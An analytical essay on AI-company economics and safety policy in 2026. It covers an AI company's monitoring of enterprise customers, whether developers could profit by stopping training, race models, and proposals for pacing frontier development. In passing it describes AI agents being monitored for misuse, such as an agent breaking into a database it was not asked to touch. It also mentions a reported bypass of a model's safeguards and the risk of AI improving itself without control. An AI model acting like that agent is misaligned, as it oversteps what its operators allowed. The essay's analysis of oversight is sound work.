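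The replacement looks more like a solution than a retreat. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. PYMNTS reported that the work had been going on for months. Anthropic could hardly have done that in the thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, so OpenAI probably didn't prompt the design. It may well have prompted the exemption or hurried the announcement, though.

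The comparison also depends on whether the new system is measured against May or June. Before June, Anthropic had no stored text from zero-retention customers to search. Once the new system replaces the exemption, Anthropic will monitor those customers more closely than it did in May, but with less human review than it demanded in June. The 30-day rule still applies to businesses that haven't received an exemption or joined the new system. On this evidence, commercial pressure led to a reasonable design and a gap of several months in the monitoring.

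Staging the same attacks under the June rule and the new system would give better evidence, by showing how many each caught and how quickly someone stopped them. If customers' staff ignore alerts that Anthropic's reviewers would have followed up, the privacy reduced safety. Anthropic could also publish the share of Fable traffic that the exemption covers. The gap mattered little if that share is small, but a large share would mean that Anthropic had largely suspended the safeguard for the customers most likely to complain.

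Ending the exemption once the new system is widely available would support Anthropic's claim that it is temporary, but extending it to each new model, as the company did with Fable 5.2, would make it look increasingly permanent. The pressure to extend it may grow now that Anthropic is a public company. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* forecast that investors' demand for predictable growth would add to the tension between financial progress and what businesses want, including trust.

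### Safety as a selling point

Caution can also bring in revenue that offsets its cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because businesses value trust and reliability. Anthropic advertises Claude Enterprise's data retention, access and audit controls to companies in regulated industries. A bank that trusts Claude with confidential work may spend more on it and be slower to leave.

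Stratechery was more suspicious of this overlap, arguing that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons but that the resulting policies always happen to suit its business. It cited the 30-day rule as an example, since records of real work are valuable for training models. It suspected that Anthropic would start training on the records if the rule drove few customers away, and noted that the company hadn't taken steps to rule this out, such as placing the data with a third party. Less than three months later, Anthropic offered to leave the data with customers. A company that mainly wanted training data probably wouldn't have done that unless it was losing more business than the data was worth.

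The dispute also showed that businesses and the public have different safety needs. Businesses want a model that behaves predictably and keeps their information confidential. The public also needs protection from misuse of the model by a business or someone using its account. In June, the customers who cared most about trust also objected most to monitoring.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards brought these interests closer together by making monitoring useful to the customer. Companies already watch for employees who misuse their access, and many told Anthropic they wanted help doing the same for AI agents. The system can warn them when an agent breaks into a database that nobody asked it to touch. Competition then helped spread monitoring. Anthropic had feared that its rivals wouldn't follow, but OpenAI now requires customers who use its system with zero retention to set up storage that OpenAI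 can monitor. It also reserves the right to exclude models from zero retention.

Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against harm to other people. A filter on dangerous biology does little for a bank and makes the model less useful to a drug company. In June, the government gave Anthropic a financial reason to take such filters seriously by suspending Fable 5. Anthropic believed officials had acted because they learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It examined a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Fable 5 was still off the market for more than two weeks.

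## The proposal to stop training and sell existing models

A developer that wanted to save more than part of its serving costs could stop training new models and keep selling its existing ones. Within months, all its subscribers would be using an older model, even though the company had not switched any of them.

The argument for this proposal starts from the fact that independent hosts sell tokens from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for much less than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for theirs. Those hosts have little reason to sell at a loss, so running a good model must be fairly cheap, and the leading companies probably earn a healthy margin on every token. If investors stopped funding AI, the companies could keep serving their existing models and use the profits to fund slower improvements.

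The usual objection is that customers soon leave a company whose models stop improving. That is a problem if only one company stops training, but if no company could afford to train a new model, none could overtake the others. Even then, hosts running the same open-weight model would compete on price, so AI could remain widely available while the companies that developed it earned very little.

### Profits without research

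On its 2025 figures, OpenAI would have failed this test, losing $1.7 billion even if it had done no research. Turning away free users, who cost about $4 billion to serve, would probably have made it profitable but would also have removed the main source of new subscribers.

Anthropic would have been easily profitable without research spending in the first half of 2026. If its research budget was $9.7 billion, cutting all of it would have turned an operating loss of $0.7 billion into a profit of $9.0 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion. The actual profit would have been smaller because of its take-or-pay contracts.

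Revenue could fall a long way before this profit became a loss. If customers left and Anthropic no longer paid to serve them, it could lose 65% of its revenue. If the customers stayed but Anthropic had to cut its prices, it could cut them by 55%.

### What growth does to the budget

A company can cover its costs without stopping training. Suppose its gross margin is 50%, ignoring staff and marketing costs. Each dollar it spends on computing for serving brings in two dollars, which covers that dollar and leaves another for research. If its computing capacity stays the same every year, it can split that capacity equally between serving and research indefinitely, without outside money.

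Suppose that capacity must triple every year, that half of it goes to serving, and that the company wants to use as much computing for research this year as it will use for serving next year. If its present capacity is 1, it will have 3 next year and use 1.5 for serving. Research alone would therefore need 1.5 this year, which is more than the company's entire present capacity.

The company could make the numbers fit by serving with a quarter of its capacity and using three quarters for research. At a 50% margin, though, the quarter that serves customers earns only half of the total computing bill, and investors have to supply the rest. In general, if m is the gross margin and capacity is multiplied by g each year, revenue covers

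1 / ((1 − m)(1 + g))

of the bill.

| Yearly growth in capacity (g) | Covered at a 50% margin | At 70% | At 85% | Margin needed to cover it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 100% | 167% | 333% | 50% |
| Doubles (2) | 67% | 111% | 222% | 67% |
| Triples (3) | 50% | 83% | 167% | 75% |
| Quadruples (4) | 40% | 67% | 133% | 80% |

At OpenAI's 2025 margin of 43%, revenue would cover 44% of the computing bill if capacity tripled. Anthropic's margin of 85% was enough even for the fourfold yearly growth in its computing bill, although its other costs still left it with a small loss. A developer that ran short of funding could therefore keep training if it stopped adding capacity. That would be a much milder step than giving up research, though competitors with more money would still pull ahead, but more slowly than if it gave up research.

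Even a developer with no competitors can have reason to train new models. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) analyzes a monopolist that chooses how large a model to train and on how much data. Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their work. A better model attracts more customers and supports a higher price, but more parameters make it more expensive to train and run. The monopolist still trains, and it trains larger models as chips get cheaper.

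How much an AI company should spend on training depends on how fast demand rises with quality. If demand rises with the logarithm of quality, companies already spend more on training than is most profitable. For current spending to be optimal, demand has to grow roughly as quality to the power of 0.77, so that doubling quality raises demand by about 70%. Even then, current spending trends stop being optimal if chips stop improving or companies run out of data. With a fixed amount of data D and chips that perform E operations per dollar, the best training budget is proportional to D²/E, so better chips would shrink it.

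Hao and Merrill deliberately leave out competitors, so their monopolist can't lose customers to a better model. Some of today's spending would make sense even without rivals, but nobody knows how much, because nobody has measured the exponent directly.

### How long an old model keeps its price

A company that stops training can charge a premium until customers can get something as good for less. This will happen, at the latest, when an open-weight model matches the company's own, because any host can offer open-weight models at close to cost.

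*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first public proprietary model to reach the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was released 64 days before Kimi's weights. No better open-weight model was available by 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

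| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Using a different index, Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on the tests used. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was barely ten weeks behind the frontier in July 2024. But SemiAnalysis, using a composite of four benchmarks, concluded that open models had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old.

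If Anthropic had stopped training after it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and open-weight developers took between 64 and 175 days to match it, Fable would have lost its advantage between mid-January and early May 2027. Proprietary competitors would probably have matched it sooner, as Google arguably did with GPT-5.

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and a fifth as much as Fable 5.1. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55, Fable 5.1 at 53 and Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot was selling Kimi at that price through its API twelve days before the weights were released.

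Some businesses respond quickly to gaps like this. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says it sends prompts to cheaper models where it can, and that this has in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use keeps growing. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, gave an earlier Kimi model extra training on legal work. The resulting model fully completed 15 of 100 test tasks for $84, while Claude Opus completed 14 for $954, so it performed about as well for less than a tenth of the cost. Tools that switch between models as needed can cut costs by up to 95%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware.

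The price customers pay for a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If Anthropic had to cut its prices at that rate, it would reach the 55% limit in four to six months. Adding the two to six months before an open-weight model catches up gives six months to a year in which a company like Anthropic could stop training and still make money. This rough estimate assumes that Anthropic sells the same number of tokens throughout, although lower prices would increase use and some customers would leave for better models.

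### Why customers might stay longer

A business that changes models faces costs that aren't in the price lists. Its engineers have to rewrite prompts, repeat their tests and connect the new model to existing software, and its lawyers may have to approve a new supplier. Some businesses have also signed contracts with minimum payments.

Many tasks don't need the best model. This would help a company that had stopped training keep its customers, since a model that sorts invoices well today will still do so next year. But it wouldn't help the company maintain its prices, because cheap open-weight models can do these tasks too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share mainly in repetitive automation.

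Lindy, the startup that saved millions by moving to DeepSeek, found DeepSeek V4 as capable as Sonnet but still uses Anthropic's models for advanced work such as coding, according to Tom's Hardware. Earlier in 2026, Interconnects wrote that many people keep paying for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while each task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it. A company that stopped training would keep customers who want the most intelligent model only until a competitor's next release.

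Subscribers are probably slower to leave than businesses that pay by the token. Because they pay a flat fee, cheap Kimi tokens save them nothing unless they cancel and set up another service. Serving subscribers would also get cheaper. SemiAnalysis predicted in June that companies could soon make a profit serving a model as good as Opus 4.8 for $20 a month. The threat to a subscription business comes from rival $20 plans with better models, which several companies were offering by December 2026.

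### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the fear of being overtaken, though its concern is safety rather than subscriptions. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which can be taken as a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

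Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

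s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is larger than e. Adding teams tends to lower the leader's safety level because the best two teams are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners on safety. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

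| | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 23% | 45% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show which changes help. Halving the enmity cuts the risk considerably. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one way to reduce enmity, which is for developers to promise in advance to share very large profits. *Racing to the precipice* also concludes that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A leader that doesn't know how close its rival is has less reason to cut corners.

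Several of the model's assumptions fit subscription businesses badly. It assumes one race with one winner, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same companies, and both grew quickly in 2026. A company that falls behind can also recover within months. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but some businesses pay more for a supplier they trust. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, whereas a leak of customer data mainly hurts the company responsible for it.

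The model describes competition in research better than competition for sales. If the first company to build an AI that can build its own successors gained a lead nobody could close, coming second would be worth very little. Anthropic told investors something similar in its prospectus. A developer that believes this has a reason to keep racing even if its subscribers would be willing to wait a year for the next AI model.

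Later work has changed two of the assumptions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and they chose the unsafe kind more often when they were behind. If companies behave similarly, a developer that paused for safety and lost its lead might take more risks when it resumed. However, a game played for small rewards is weak evidence about how a company with a board, lawyers and regulators would behave.

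Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that set their pace under a shared risk of disaster. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the results, the firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. This differs from the older model's finding that information is dangerous, because teams in that model make one choice and can't respond to each other. Firms that meet repeatedly can slow down together, provided each can see the other doing so.

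### Pacing the frontier

In 2026 the companies themselves began to discuss such an arrangement. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories thought competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

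Anthropic's offer has been conditional from the start. In June it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows it down least. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus in the same way.

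*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, goes further than the June offer by calling for legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate control. But it is less favorable to stopping or pausing, which it describes as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are large. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Withholding Mythos is a plausible example, though Anthropic may have given up little by doing so.

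In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing a speed limit for AI development on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses over time and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. That disclosure would make rivals less careful in a one-off race, but it would let them check on each other in a lasting agreement.

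Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A cap on loss would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train. Either way, a company might obey the limit without cutting its research budget.

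In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a limit on loss better than nothing but worse than other methods, partly because companies could game it. For example, a developer could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the computing used to make models more capable. Companies would log how their chips were used, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. In one example, the share spent on improving capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share spent on serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. Dean and Larsen estimate that, with additional checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6%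 even if a company tried to cheat. The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research, since work on making a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

### What a joint slowdown would do to profits

Reallocating chips suits companies with fixed computing commitments, because they can sell the capacity they no longer use for research. Anthropic used about 27% of its computing for serving in the first half of 2026. If it had raised that to 51% without buying more chips, it could have served 1.9 times as many tokens for the same total cost. Its profit would have risen if it could sell them all without cutting prices by more than 47%. Anthropic was short of capacity for much of the year, so it could probably have sold at least some of the extra tokens at full price. Each 10% increase in sales at full price would have brought in another $1.6 billion over the six months.

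Prices would depend on what other developers did. If OpenAI and Google moved their chips to serving at the same time, the supply of tokens would jump and prices would fall. But each model would stay near the top for longer and have more time to recover its development costs, which would have taken GPT-5 about ten months. Subscribers would also have less reason to cancel. Amodei argues that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is plausible for the companies in the lead.

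Competitors that agree to release less can usually charge more, so US antitrust law normally treats such agreements as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for violations, would also prove an illegal agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it had caused. Pausing alone would carry little legal risk but would also achieve little. Felstead regards a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds as the cleanest solution, since developers would then be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

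The leader would gain most from a slowdown that preserved everyone's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A proposal can serve Anthropic's interests and still make AI safer, but the objection is a good reason to let somebody else set and check the limits. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay even though their companies were behind, which counts a little against the idea that only the leader benefits, though they give up nothing by supporting an agreement that may never exist.

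Developers outside the agreement would gain too. If the leading companies stopped improving their models and Moonshot continued at its present speed, Moonshot would close a three-month gap in about three months. If the leaders slowed to half speed, it would take six. The leaders would then be competing with open-weight models of the same quality at a fraction of the price, and their extra profits would disappear. Moonshot might also slow down if it relies on the leaders' published methods or their models' answers. A slowdown that left out Chinese developers could still bring a few months of extra profits, but a company planning its finances couldn't count on much more.

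Suppliers and shareholders have more to lose. Existing contracts protect data centre owners for some years, but after that a slower industry would order fewer chips. Investors have priced AI companies for rapid growth, and better models are one of its main sources, so a company's share price could fall even while its profits rose. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Customers would get more of today's models, perhaps at lower prices, but wait longer for better ones.
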